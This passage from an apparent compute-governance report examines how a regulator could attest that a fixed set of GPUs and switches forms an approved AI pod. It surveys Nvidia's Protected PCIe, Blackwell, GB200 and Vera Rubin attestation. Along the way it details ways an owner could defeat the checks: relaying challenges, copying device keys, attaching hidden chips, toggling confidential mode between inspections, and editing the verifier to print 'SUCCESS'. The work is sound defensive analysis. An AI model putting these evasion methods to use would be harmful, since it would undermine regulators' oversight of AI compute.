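- Every measurement matches a reference value.
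- Both ends report each link, so if GPU 5 lists switch 2, switch 2 also lists GPU 5.
- The reported links are the 32 links in *L*, with none missing and none extra.
- No report contains a peer that is absent from *L*.

Each of the 8 GPUs reports 4 peers and each of the 4 switches reports 8, which gives 64 entries, two for each link. In some servers, a GPU has several connections to the same switch. The list then has to cover each port separately, or an owner could divert one of the connections to another machine while the GPU and switch still appeared to be connected.

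Using one nonce for all 12 devices matters because the owner could move cables between reports. With separate nonces and no common deadline, an owner could collect the GPUs' reports in the morning, rewire the server at noon and collect the switches' reports in the afternoon. A pod could easily have several verifiers, for example if one company makes the GPUs and another makes the network cards. Richardson and colleagues discuss letting the verifiers share a nonce signed by the one that starts the process, or letting each use its own. A shared nonce would be the safer choice. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out ways for such verifiers to coordinate.

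Step 2 is necessary because a fresh signature can cover old information. The IETF warns that a device may have generated the values in its report long before it signed them. Without step 2, a GPU that authenticated its switches on Monday could list the same neighbours in a report on Friday, with a new nonce and a valid signature.

### What the rule catches and what it misses

Suppose an owner tampers with GPU 5 or tries to add a ninth GPU. The other devices work correctly unless stated otherwise.

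| What the owner does | What the verifier receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Removes GPU 5 | 11 reports; all 4 switches report an empty port | Reject |
| Replaces GPU 5 with an unregistered chip | 11 valid reports; all 4 switches report an unknown or unauthenticated peer | Reject |
| Swaps GPU 5 with a genuine GPU in another pod | 12 valid signatures; 8 of 64 peer entries are wrong | Reject |
| Connects a ninth GPU to spare switch ports | 12 valid signatures; every switch involved reports an extra peer | Reject |
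| Connects a ninth GPU through the main processor or a network card | 12 correct reports | Accept |
| Puts an unregistered chip in GPU 5's place and relays GPU 5's answers from elsewhere | 12 correct reports | Accept, unless the protocol also limits delay |
| Copies GPU 5's key into another device and puts it in GPU 5's place | 12 correct reports | Accept |

The swap shows why the devices have to report their peers. GPU 5 still works, runs the right firmware and can answer the verifier from inside the other pod. But its report lists four switches from the other pod, and its old switches list a GPU that isn't on *L*. A verifier that accepted any certificate from the manufacturer would find nothing wrong with either GPU. The IETF gives a similar example of a company that wants to admit its own laptops to its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer.

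Requiring both ends to report each link makes it harder to lie about the links on the list. If GPU 5 falsely reports a link to switch 2, switch 2's report won't match, so the owner has to compromise both devices for the false link to be accepted. With *g* compromised GPUs and *s* compromised switches, the owner can invent up to *g* × *s* of the 32 links, so two of each would be enough to invent four.

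Two-ended reporting gives much less protection against a link that should not exist. If an owner compromises switch 1 while it is running, the switch's start-up measurements may still be correct, and it can leave a ninth GPU out of its report. The verifier never requests a report from the ninth GPU because it isn't a member, and all 64 expected entries match. In this server, a GPU connected to only one of the four switches would have about a quarter of the normal bandwidth, which might still be enough to be useful.

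The ninth GPU, attached to the main processor, goes undetected for a simpler reason. It connects over PCIe, and the 12 reports cover only the links between GPUs and switches. One remedy is to add the processors and network cards to the list. With two processors and eight network cards, the verifier would require 22 reports, plus reports from any PCIe switches. Every port on every device would have to lead to another member, stay empty or appear on *L* as a permitted outside connection. If all these devices reported correctly, a hidden chip could communicate with the pod only through a permitted outside port or by some physical means that the devices don't detect.

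That is a considerable improvement, but the verifier still depends on every device that could connect to a hidden one. No set of signatures can prove that the owner has no other chips, because a chip that is never asked to sign leaves no trace in the reports. To find evidence of undeclared chips, the verifier has to look for their effects, such as unexplained network traffic.

Copying a key is even harder to detect from the reports, because the device with the copy can also authenticate to the switches as GPU 5. Encrypting the links doesn't help, because the switches give the copy its session keys. A registry that compares reports from many pods would detect GPU 5 if it appeared in two of them, but the owner can avoid detection by using the original chip only with unregistered equipment.

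### Relays and distance bounding

In the relay attack, the unregistered chip in GPU 5's slot doesn't have GPU 5's key. When switch 1 sends a challenge, the chip passes it to the real GPU 5 in another room and returns the answer. It also relays GPU 5's challenge to switch 1 and returns that answer, so GPU 5 authenticates switch 1. GPU 5 and switch 1 then list each other in their reports, and the verifier finds all 32 links in place. The unregistered chip can then use the connection to exchange training data with the rest of the pod.

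This is an open problem for companies that build such systems. In a June 2026 talk, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said that one of the challenges Nvidia has encountered is binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution.

Encryption can make the relay much less useful. GPU 5 and switch 1 can agree on a session key in the same exchange in which they authenticate each other, then encrypt everything that follows. The chip in the middle still carries the data but can't read it or alter it undetected, so it works like a long cable. The protocol has to tie the key agreement to the authentication, for instance by having both ends sign a hash of the whole exchange. If they authenticate first and set up encryption separately, the owner may be able to substitute a chip between the two steps.

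Distance bounding works even on unencrypted links, by measuring how long an answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a switch receives an answer after time *t*, and a genuine GPU needs at least time *p* to process the challenge, the GPU can be no further away than

*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*) / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. Relaying a challenge to a GPU 100 metres away adds at least 667 nanoseconds to the round trip. Signals in cables travel at around two-thirds of the speed of light, so an ordinary relay would take longer, but a careful designer would assume that the owner can use a faster route.

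An error of 1 nanosecond in the timing changes the estimated distance by 15 centimetres, so an error of 50 nanoseconds changes it by 7.5 metres. That is accurate enough to distinguish a GPU in the expected rack from one in another building, but not from one in the next rack. The time a chip takes to produce an ordinary signature varies far too much for this. If it varies by 10 microseconds, the distance is uncertain by 1.5 kilometres. Over the internet, where delays can vary by a millisecond, the uncertainty is 150 kilometres. A remote verifier could check roughly which region a pod is in, but devices inside the pod would have to check which rack a GPU is in.

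Distance-bounding protocols therefore do the slow cryptography before the timed part. In one common design, the switch and GPU 5 first use a shared secret to derive two strings of 64 random-looking bits. The switch then sends 64 one-bit challenges in quick succession. For each challenge, the GPU returns the next bit from the first string if the challenge is 0 and from the second if it is 1. A simple circuit can do this very quickly.

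A relay chip next to the switch can guess the challenges and send them to the distant GPU in advance. Half of its guesses will be right, and for those it will already have the correct reply. For the other half it has to guess the reply, and will again be right half the time. Its chance of success is 3/4 per round and (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million, for all 64 rounds.

The switch and the GPU would both need timing circuits built into their ports, since firmware adds too much variable delay. Distance bounding also does nothing against a nearby device with a copied key, and a compromised GPU 5 could give both strings to the chip in its slot. Where the links are already encrypted, distance bounding only adds a way to show that the pod's members are close together. This may matter to a government that wants to know which country the pod is in, but it doesn't stop the owner from using nearby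 undeclared chips.

### Larger groups and heartbeats

Researchers have studied group attestation for more than a decade, mostly for sensors, vehicles and industrial controllers. *SEDA Scalable Embedded Device Attestation* introduced what it calls the first attestation scheme for large groups, or "swarms", with a security model and two working prototypes. Wang, Sun and Yao explain that SEDA arranges the devices in a tree with the verifier at the root, and each device checks its children. According to *slimIoT* (2018), combined reports pass from child to parent up to the verifier.

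The tree saves time because many devices check their children at once. Suppose each level takes 50 milliseconds. A tree with 20 levels, in which every device has two children, contains about a million devices and would finish in 1 second. A verifier that spent 50 milliseconds on each device in turn would need about 14.5 hours. (These are illustrative numbers, not SEDA's simulation results.)

AI pods have less need to combine reports this way. A verifier that checks 1,000 signatures per second could process reports from 100,000 chips in 100 seconds. It would also keep the details of every link, which a combined result might not contain. In a tree, the verifier has to trust each parent to check its children correctly. In a balanced binary tree of 15 devices, one compromised device just below the top can vouch for itself and the six below it. SEDA also assumes that nobody physically attacks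 the devices, which doesn't fit a pod whose owner may be the attacker. However, *slimIoT* describes SANA, a successor to SEDA whose signature scheme lets anyone check the result, so two governments that distrust each other could both verify the same report.

According to *slimIoT*, only three group schemes had considered physical attacks by 2018: DARPA, SCAPI and SALAD. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues designed DARPA (Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks) to address the limits of earlier attestation methods, which concentrated on malicious software. Its devices regularly send one another messages, called heartbeats, to show that they are still present. An attacker who wants to open a device usually has to disconnect it for a while, and the other devices record its absence. The interval between heartbeats therefore has to be shorter than the quickest plausible attack.

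In the 12-device pod, each device could send an authenticated heartbeat to every neighbour every 10 seconds. This would take 64 messages per round, a trivial load on these links. If the quickest way to open GPU 5 kept it offline for 10 minutes, each of its four switches would miss about 60 heartbeats. If every device had to message every other device separately, each round would take 132 messages, or 5,112 in a 72-device pod.

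The acceptance rule is limited because a report describes the pod at only one moment. The IETF points out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. Checking at unpredictable times makes this harder to exploit. If checks arrive at random, once an hour on average, an owner who rewires the pod for three hours has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all of them (e⁻³). For ten hours, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. But an owner who needs only ten minutes, perhaps to install a device that will stay hidden afterwards, has an 85 percent chance of avoiding a check. Heartbeats every 10 seconds would help here, because the verifier could later see that a member had been missing.

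The owner could take all 12 devices offline together and blame a power cut, leaving no device running to record the others' absence. The verifier could detect the gap by requiring a regular message from the pod, but would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Innocent gaps will happen too. At the rate of GPU interruptions that Meta reported while training Llama 3, a pod with 8 GPUs would have an interruption about every 17 months, not counting maintenance and power failures. A camera or a battery-powered tamper sensor could provide evidence about what happened while the pod was off.

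Heartbeats also miss attacks that leave the device running. An owner who exploits a firmware flaw over the network doesn't need to disconnect anything, and connecting an extra chip may not interrupt the existing links.

### Checking the protocol and the code

A protocol can fail even if an attacker never breaks a signature or opens a chip. Researchers look for such failures with formal analysis, in which software explores a mathematical model of the protocol. The model usually includes an attacker who can read, block and change any message but can't break the cryptography.

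Cremers, Dax and Naska first modelled the three modes of SPDM 1.2, which differ in how devices prove their identity or set up sessions. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) later modelled the whole protocol, including the interactions between modes. This time the software found an attack that combined messages from different modes. It let someone on the network break authentication in the mode where two devices rely on a key they already share. The paper proposed a fix and proved that the corrected protocol excludes such attacks.

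In a pod, this flaw could have let an attacker connect an unregistered device to a link without knowing the key, if the manufacturer had given the GPUs and switches shared keys at the factory and relied on this mode to check neighbours. An uncompromised switch would then have reported the wrong peer. Pod protocol designers should therefore analyse the acceptance rule together with the SPDM exchanges beneath it. It would be useful to prove that, whenever the verifier accepts a nonce, every pair of neighbours on *L* authenticated each other after the verifier generated that nonce. The proof would have to assume that nobody had copied the members' keys, and it could not rule out an undeclared chip.

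Even a sound protocol depends on the firmware that implements it. A bug in the code that reads incoming messages could let an owner take over the root of trust by sending a malformed message. *NVIDIA* (2023), a technical paper by AdaCore, a company that makes tools for high-reliability software, describes a project to reduce this risk. AdaCore and Nvidia used RecordFlux and SPARK to implement part of SPDM 1.1 as a library for Nvidia's firmware. RecordFlux generates code from precise descriptions of message formats, and SPARK can prove that a program is free of certain errors, such as reading beyond the end of a buffer.

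Such proofs used to require so much expert work that few projects had the resources for them. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

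The project started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 of these compiled test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof for the checker Rocq. A typical program had 18,000 instructions and about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. That is too much for a person to write or read, but Rocq can check it mechanically.

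Proofs about compiled code are particularly useful for attestation, because a device measures its compiled firmware. A manufacturer could prove a property of one exact firmware file and publish the file's hash as the reference value. The verifier could then compare the measurement in a device's report with that hash to check that the device had started the file the proof covers. If the proof covered only the source code, the verifier would also have to trust the compiler that produced the firmware.

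None of Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries covers a pod protocol, and a program that never crashes can still send a false report. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. For a pod, the specification should require the firmware to report every port and to name a peer only after authenticating it. Engineers would have to write these requirements themselves, because existing fuzz tests would not supply them.

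The proof would also assume that the processor executes each instruction as modeled. A voltage attack that makes the chip skip a signature check violates this assumption, but the firmware file would still have the right hash and a valid proof.

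## Shipping systems: what multi-GPU servers and racks already attest

Nvidia already sells a product, Protected PCIe (PPCIE), that checks eight GPUs and four switches as a group, the same numbers as in the 12-device example. It runs on servers with Hopper-generation H100 or H200 GPUs. A customer who rents such a server can use it to confirm that the cloud company can't read their data. Nvidia didn't design PPCIE to restrict anyone, but it is the closest existing counterpart to pod attestation because its last stage checks how the devices are connected.

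### The stages of the Hopper check

NVIDIA announced Protected PCIe as a mode in which all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server belong to one confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a physical one. In a confidential virtual machine, the operator of the physical computer can't read the memory. The server's main processor provides this isolation, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX.

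The user starts the verifier program, which works through 16 steps that NVIDIA's *Architecture* lists for the current version. They come down to this:

1. The verifier counts the GPUs and switches.
2. It runs pre-checks to confirm that each GPU, and then each switch, is set up for confidential computing.
3. It collects signed evidence from the GPUs and checks it, either on the server or by sending it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
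4. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
5. If the switches pass too, it runs a topology check.
6. It sets the GPUs to a ready state and shows the user the results.

The count covers only what the virtual machine can detect. The physical machine's operator decides which devices the virtual machine receives, so a ninth GPU the operator keeps for another purpose wouldn't appear in the count.

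Most of the cryptographic checks happen in the third step. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier records about each GPU. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain, and queries NVIDIA's servers for any revoked certificates in the chain. It compares the measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's reference values. It also records whether secure boot is on and whether anyone has enabled the GPU's debugging features, which could let an owner bypass other protections. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a similar list for switches, but it doesn't include driver measurements.

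NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a complete run on a server with eight GPUs and four switches. The verifier generates one nonce for the GPUs and, after they pass, a second for the switches. The acceptance rule above uses a single nonce, but the difference matters less here than it would in a pod with cables. The GPUs and switches in these servers sit on one large circuit board, so an owner could hardly rewire them in the seconds between the two nonces.

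The current version can also read previously collected evidence from files. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* gives a command that takes a GPU file, a switch file and one nonce for both. A remote verifier could use this by choosing the nonce and asking the owner for the two files, but it would have to set its own deadline for the reply.

### What the topology check can compare

NVIDIA says only that the topology check ensures the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration. The check could do this using identifiers in the claims. Each switch's claims have a field for the switch's own PDI and another for the PDIs of the GPUs it connects to. Each GPU's claims have a field for the PDIs of its switches.

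Nvidia expands PDI in two ways. The guide to the claims uses "physical data interface", while *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_pdi*, a page for programmers, uses "Per Device Identifier". The second fits better because the function on that page returns one number for each GPU. The number has 64 bits, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*.

If every GPU lists four switches and every switch lists eight GPUs, the verifier has 64 entries to compare, as in the acceptance rule. Suppose an owner has two of these servers, A and B, and submits a GPU report from B with the other reports from A. Every signature is valid, but the GPU from B lists B's four switches, whose PDIs don't match those of A's switches. The check can therefore reject a set of reports assembled from different machines. Intel's service would not detect this mismatch, because its overall pass covers only individual GPUs.

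Checking in the other direction is harder because the GPU claims have no field for the GPU's own PDI. A verifier can establish from the claims alone that all four switches list the same eight PDIs, but not which PDI belongs to which GPU. It could get each GPU's PDI from the driver, but that value would come from software in the virtual machine, not from the GPU's signed report.

The PDI fields are also optional, and version 2.0 of the claims format doesn't have them. A regulator would need to require version 3.0 and treat a missing list of neighbours as a failure.

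A PDI is an identifier, and a device can report its neighbour's PDI without having authenticated the neighbour. The acceptance rule requires each device to challenge the neighbour on every port and list it only after receiving a valid signature, but the claims contain no result of such a challenge. If a switch simply reads a 64-bit number that arrives over the link, an unregistered chip could send the PDI of a genuine GPU. The chance that two devices share a random 64-bit number is negligible, but randomness doesn't prevent deliberate copying.

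The other difference is that a fixed-set pod has a list of the specific devices that belong to it, while Protected PCIe checks only for genuine Nvidia devices in the expected arrangement. If an owner replaces a GPU with another genuine H100, the server should still pass. This suits cloud customers, because the cloud company has to be able to repair its machines, but a regulator would want to know that the GPU had changed.

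A regulator could use the same reports to check whether the devices are the 12 on its own list, because the claims for both GPUs and switches include a Universal Entity ID. The verifier may be able to make this comparison itself, since it tests its results against a policy in Rego, a language for writing rules. NVIDIA's worked example uses built-in policies that the user can't configure, but the *Quick Start Guide* for the current version describes an option for supplying a policy file. A regulator could write the 12 IDs into that file for the verifier to check against.

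### Unencrypted links on Hopper

Protected PCIe encrypts data sent over PCIe between the processor and the GPUs, but data sent between the GPUs over NVLink is unencrypted.

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode trusts NVLink to improve speed. Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that the usual confidential mode treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so a unit called the copy engine has to encrypt everything before it leaves one GPU and decrypt it at the next, which can slow some workloads. Protected PCIe skips this work.

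A user on Nvidia's developer forum asked whether a physical attack could therefore expose the data. The reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that it could and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It also suggests the attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert a monitor, and the monitor might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice slower performance or corrupted data.

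The last of these reasons assumes that the user and the attacker are different people. If a pod's owner modifies its own board, the owner both causes the slowdown and notices it. The owner also doesn't need to spy on its own data, but an unencrypted link would let it connect a device that has no keys, such as an extra chip that trades gradients with the authorised ones. The topology check would then depend entirely on the PDIs being accurate.

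### Encrypted links on Blackwell, and their cost

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink in hardware. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this costs. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each workload twice, with confidential computing on and off, keeping the disks and the GPUs the same. Both work at Confidential.ai. Their measurements of the links themselves used four of the GPUs:

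| Test | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-to-GPU reading, by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| GPU-to-GPU writing, by computing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay for a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times |

All-reduce averages gradients across GPUs. Asad and Grunseid put the loss of speed for all-reduce and all-to-all at about 10 percent, but the speeds they list imply 16 percent for all-reduce and 13 percent for all-to-all.

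A real workload spends only part of its time on communication, so it slows down less. Text generation was about 1 to 3 percent slower when Asad and Grunseid configured the software well. With standard settings, the slowdown could reach 30 to 40 percent, mostly because each command the processor sends to a GPU travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. This delay is unrelated to NVLink. In one synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the delay made each step 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the step took 4 percent longer than without encryption.

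Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower, entirely because of encrypted communication. That is about the same as losing one of the GPUs. A pod's owner would notice the slowdown from encrypted links when training models, but barely when running them. This difference suits a policy meant to allow running models and limit training, though the slowdown is far too small to work as a limit.

When confidential computing is on, encryption also prevents programs on Blackwell from using NVSwitch multicast, in which the switch copies one GPU's data to many others. Petrie and Aarne anticipated this kind of conflict when they proposed giving each switch its own keys.

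An unregistered chip can't read encrypted traffic without a key, so a regulator would need to know which devices can obtain one. If any genuine Blackwell GPU can, encryption excludes other hardware but not a spare B200 from the owner's storeroom. Asad and Grunseid benchmark performance, which can't show which devices can obtain a key, and they assume the security guarantee holds. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test links between servers.

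### The GB200 switch tray

Nvidia's later systems extend NVLink beyond a single server. The GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. The GPUs sit in 18 compute trays and the switches in nine separate trays. The rack is physically much closer to a fixed-set pod than an eight-GPU server is, but its parts connect through removable cable cartridges, so a verifier can't assume that a circuit board keeps them in place.

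NVIDIA's attestation guide, which it updated in March 2026, describes what one switch tray can report. The tray has several roots of trust, each with a private key that only it can use:

| Part of the tray | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Management controller | Its own firmware |
| Programmable logic chip | Its configuration |
| Processor | Its start-up firmware |
| Two NVSwitch chips | Firmware of each switch |
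| Processor's TPM (a standard security chip) | Boot loaders and some start-up settings |

For the first four rows, reports are collected by the management controller, a small computer with its own network port that lets an operator monitor and restart the tray. A verifier logs in to the controller, picks a component and supplies a nonce. The controller passes the request on over SPDM, and the component signs its measurements. The verifier then downloads the signed measurements and a certificate chain that ends at Nvidia's certificate authority. The TPM's report goes through the tray's processor instead.

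This is out-of-band attestation, meaning the request doesn't go through the software running the workload. A regulator could check a tray while the pod was busy, without asking the owner to install a program in its virtual machine. The controller can't forge the other components' signatures, but it belongs to the owner, who issues the login and can unplug the network cable.

The tray also has another interface, on which the nonce is optional. If the caller omits it, the management controller generates one. This is convenient for an administrator, but a remote verifier that accepted a controller-generated nonce would have no proof that the report was fresh.

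Each switch tray produces five SPDM reports and one TPM report, so a rack's nine switch trays produce 54 reports, not counting any from the compute trays. These reports all concern firmware and settings. The guide's table of attested content has no entry for ports or neighbours, so the wiring would be unknown even if all 54 passed.

If a regulator requests attestation from the second NVSwitch in tray 4, the owner could use a computer in front of the management port to forward the request to tray 4 of another rack. The reply would have a valid signature and the right nonce, and would list the right firmware. A list of each tray's certificates, recorded when the rack was new, would expose the substitution. It wouldn't expose the forwarding if the owner had moved the original switch to the other rack, because the reply would then carry the expected certificate.

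NVIDIA's racks already have some of the missing information. NVIDIA's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, which covers the software that manages NVLink in a rack, includes a slot number and a 13-character chassis serial number in each tray's location. The serial number comes from one of the cable cartridges at the back of the rack, so it helps identify what the tray is plugged into. At present this information is for operators. If each tray read the serial number directly and signed it with its slot number and the verifier's nonce, the verifier would have evidence that the tray was in the expected rack. An owner might still be able to copy the serial number to another cartridge, so this would supplement authenticating neighbours, not replace it.

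### Vera Rubin and the rack as one system

A GB200 rack can't run as a single confidential system because its CPU, Grace, doesn't support confidential computing. NVIDIA's technical article on its next platform, Vera Rubin, lists the feature as not available on Grace but supported on Grace's successor, Vera.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Nvidia described it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and credited this to the new processor. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus across the GPUs, processors and NVLink network. The platform has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists hardware-level attestation among its features.

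This would come close to the pod designs of Petrie and Aarne, in which encryption determines which chips can take part. It would also stop chips without keys from using PCIe to get around the restriction, since that connection is encrypted too. But an announcement is weaker evidence than the Hopper documentation, where anyone can follow the stages and look up each claim. To judge a rack in the same way, a verifier would want to know which identifiers its 72 GPUs report and how the system determines that they belong together.

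In June 2026, Nvidia still found it difficult to treat dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system, according to Nertney and Gilson's talk, which covered attestation for Vera Rubin. They listed three open problems that the industry has to solve together: binding components to prevent relay and substitution, inconsistent implementations by different companies, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, which are the rules that turn claims into a decision.

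Inconsistent implementations would make verification slower and more expensive, especially if a pod contained network cards from another company. Because policy standards have gaps, a regulator would have to write much of its acceptance rule itself. Without binding, even a perfect acceptance rule could pass a pod whose parts were in two buildings.

The same talk covered attestation outside confidential computing, for example in Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software. This could help a regulator, who does not need to hide the owner's data from the owner and would prefer not to impose the overhead of doing so on every pod.

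### Other companies' systems

Several companies offer verifiers for Nvidia's hardware, which reduces a customer's dependence on Nvidia but doesn't end it. Intel lets customers of its Trust Authority service use a local verifier, so that a check doesn't fail because Nvidia's attestation service is unavailable. Intel can decide independently whether a measurement matches its reference value, but the verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

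A Google Cloud API includes a record for each NVSwitch, which can hold the switch's identifier, certificate chain and signed SPDM report. Because the report arrives in its original form, the recipient can repeat the check instead of relying on someone else's summary. A pod protocol should also deliver the original reports, particularly under an agreement between governments that each want to examine the same evidence.

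Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, raise a different difficulty because the links between them can change. A TPU v4 pod contains 4,096 chips in blocks of 64, connected by optical switches that can be reconfigured by command. Google can arrange the same hardware differently for different jobs, or route around a broken block. A fixed set of chips is still feasible, but a list of 32 fixed links wouldn't work. The verifier would need either a new signed list for each arrangement or a rule that described all the permitted arrangements, and the optical switches would have to attest their own settings.

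### The five properties

Measured against the five things a verifier has to establish about a pod, the documented systems compare like this:

| System | Right devices | Right firmware | Internal links | Outside communication | Unopened hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper server with Protected PCIe | Genuine devices; specific ones if the verifier keeps a list | GPUs and switches | Compares reported PDIs; traffic is unencrypted | Not covered | Not covered |
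| Blackwell server with eight GPUs | Genuine GPUs | GPUs | Traffic is encrypted | Not covered | Not covered |
| GB200 switch tray | A certificate for each root of trust | Switches, processor, controller and logic chip | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Nvidia is working on attesting the rack as one system | Hardware-level attestation | Traffic is encrypted; binding was an open problem in June 2026 | Not a stated aim | Not a stated aim |
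| Intel Trust Authority | Up to eight genuine Nvidia GPUs per request | GPUs | Not in its overall pass | Not covered | Not covered |

Firmware is the strongest column, as it was for single chips. Internal links have improved most with each generation.

The gaps in the last column follow from the threat that Nvidia designed for. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of H100 confidential computing from IBM and Ohio State University, describes a threat model in which an attacker may control the host's operating system, install different GPU firmware, tamper with traffic on the PCIe connection, and remove a GPU from the machine. The model excludes opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This is reassuring for a customer whose cloud provider would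 have to risk an expensive GPU for one set of data, but a pod's owner might think it worth ruining several GPUs to extract a single key.

### When a regulator runs the check

A cloud customer wants to know whether the check passes, and doesn't upload its data if it fails. The regulator of a pod has nothing comparable to withhold, because the owner already has the data and the models. The user has to start Protected PCIe's verifier, and an owner who never does loses nothing that matters to them. Making operating licences depend on attestation reports that pass verification would give the regulator leverage.

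A pod's owner also controls more of the machine than confidential computing assumes. Usually the cloud company runs the host and the customer runs the confidential virtual machine, so each limits the other, but a pod's owner runs both from the first day. Gu and colleagues point out that if an attacker takes over the virtual machine, the GPU's protection fails too.

One consequence is that the printed result is worthless to a regulator. The verifier is an openly available Python program that needs administrator rights, and an owner could edit it to print "SUCCESS" at every stage. The regulator has to obtain the raw evidence and check the signatures on its own computers. Using files and a nonce as the *Quick Start Guide* allows, a check of a Hopper server could work as follows:

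1. The regulator sends the owner a nonce and allows, for example, 60 seconds for a reply.
2. The owner's server collects evidence from eight GPUs and four switches, and returns two files.
3. The regulator checks 12 signatures and 12 sets of measurements, using Nvidia's root certificate and reference values.
4. It compares the 12 identities with its own list and the PDIs with one another.

The owner would find it hard to fake any of this without copying a key or feeding a device false information about its neighbour. But a pass only describes the system at the time of the check. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* gives the commands that the host's administrator uses to set each GPU's mode. Gu and colleagues found that the setting for confidential mode can be stored in memory attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. An owner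 could therefore switch confidential mode on for an inspection and off again afterwards. Unannounced checks would make this inconvenient. A regulator could also have the firmware prevent the GPU from leaving confidential mode, but only Nvidia can sign such firmware.

Nvidia would have a great deal of power in any such scheme, because it issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the server that reports whether a certificate is still valid. It can revoke a device's certificate or place it on hold, and the verifier then receives a warning or a failure. A regulator could ask Nvidia to do this for a GPU that had disappeared from a pod. But a government that bought pods under an international agreement might worry that a US company, perhaps under pressure from Washington, could use the same power to make those pods appear to be in violation.

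A regulator can take over part of this role. If inspectors record each device's public key when the pod is new, they no longer need Nvidia to tell them which devices belong to it. They could also store signed copies of the reference values, so that nobody can change them quietly later. But they would still have to trust the firmware that the values describe. Much of it is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to infer the jobs of several components by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. They found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia patents named different internal GPU processors as the one responsible for attestation. Their server didn't yet support the multi-GPU mode, so they tested one GPU at a time and didn't cover the topology check.

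The biggest omission for a fixed-set pod is communication with outside machines. Confidential computing customers want their data protected when it leaves the server, but have no reason to limit how fast it leaves. None of the GPU or switch claims covers a network card, a port to another machine or a speed limit. These servers often have eight network cards, one for each GPU, that each carry 400 gigabits per second. Together the cards can carry 400 gigabytes per second, which is 400 times the Bureau of Industry and Security's example limit, and the server would still pass every stage of Nvidia's check.

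Confidential computing slows this traffic somewhat as a side effect. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the processor to a B200 at 3.5 gigabytes per second with encryption and 51.6 without it. If outgoing data had to take a route this slow, and all eight GPUs could use it at once, the server could send about 28 gigabytes per second, which is far less than its network cards allow but still 28 times the Bureau's limit.

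Nvidia's racks are even further from a closed pod, because they are meant to be joined together. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single accelerator within a larger "AI factory", and the rack includes network cards. Each Rubin GPU has a PCIe connection that can carry 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. To turn such a rack into a fixed-set pod, the manufacturer would have to remove most of the network cards or restrict them in firmware, then have the remaining ones sign reports about their speed and the data they had carried.

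Operators have tools that cover outside links. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool works from a spreadsheet of the expected nodes and connections, down to the ports and cable part numbers. A pod's membership list would need nearly the same information about its network connections. But NVIDIA made the tool to help technicians find their own wiring mistakes, and the owner supplies both the spreadsheet and the computer that runs the comparison. A regulator could require a signed copy of the spreadsheet when the pod is installed. To learn whether the cables still match it, the regulator would need network cards and switches that authenticate their neighbours, or a measurement that the owner's software can't alter.

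## Measurement experiments: checking a pod by its timing and its network traffic

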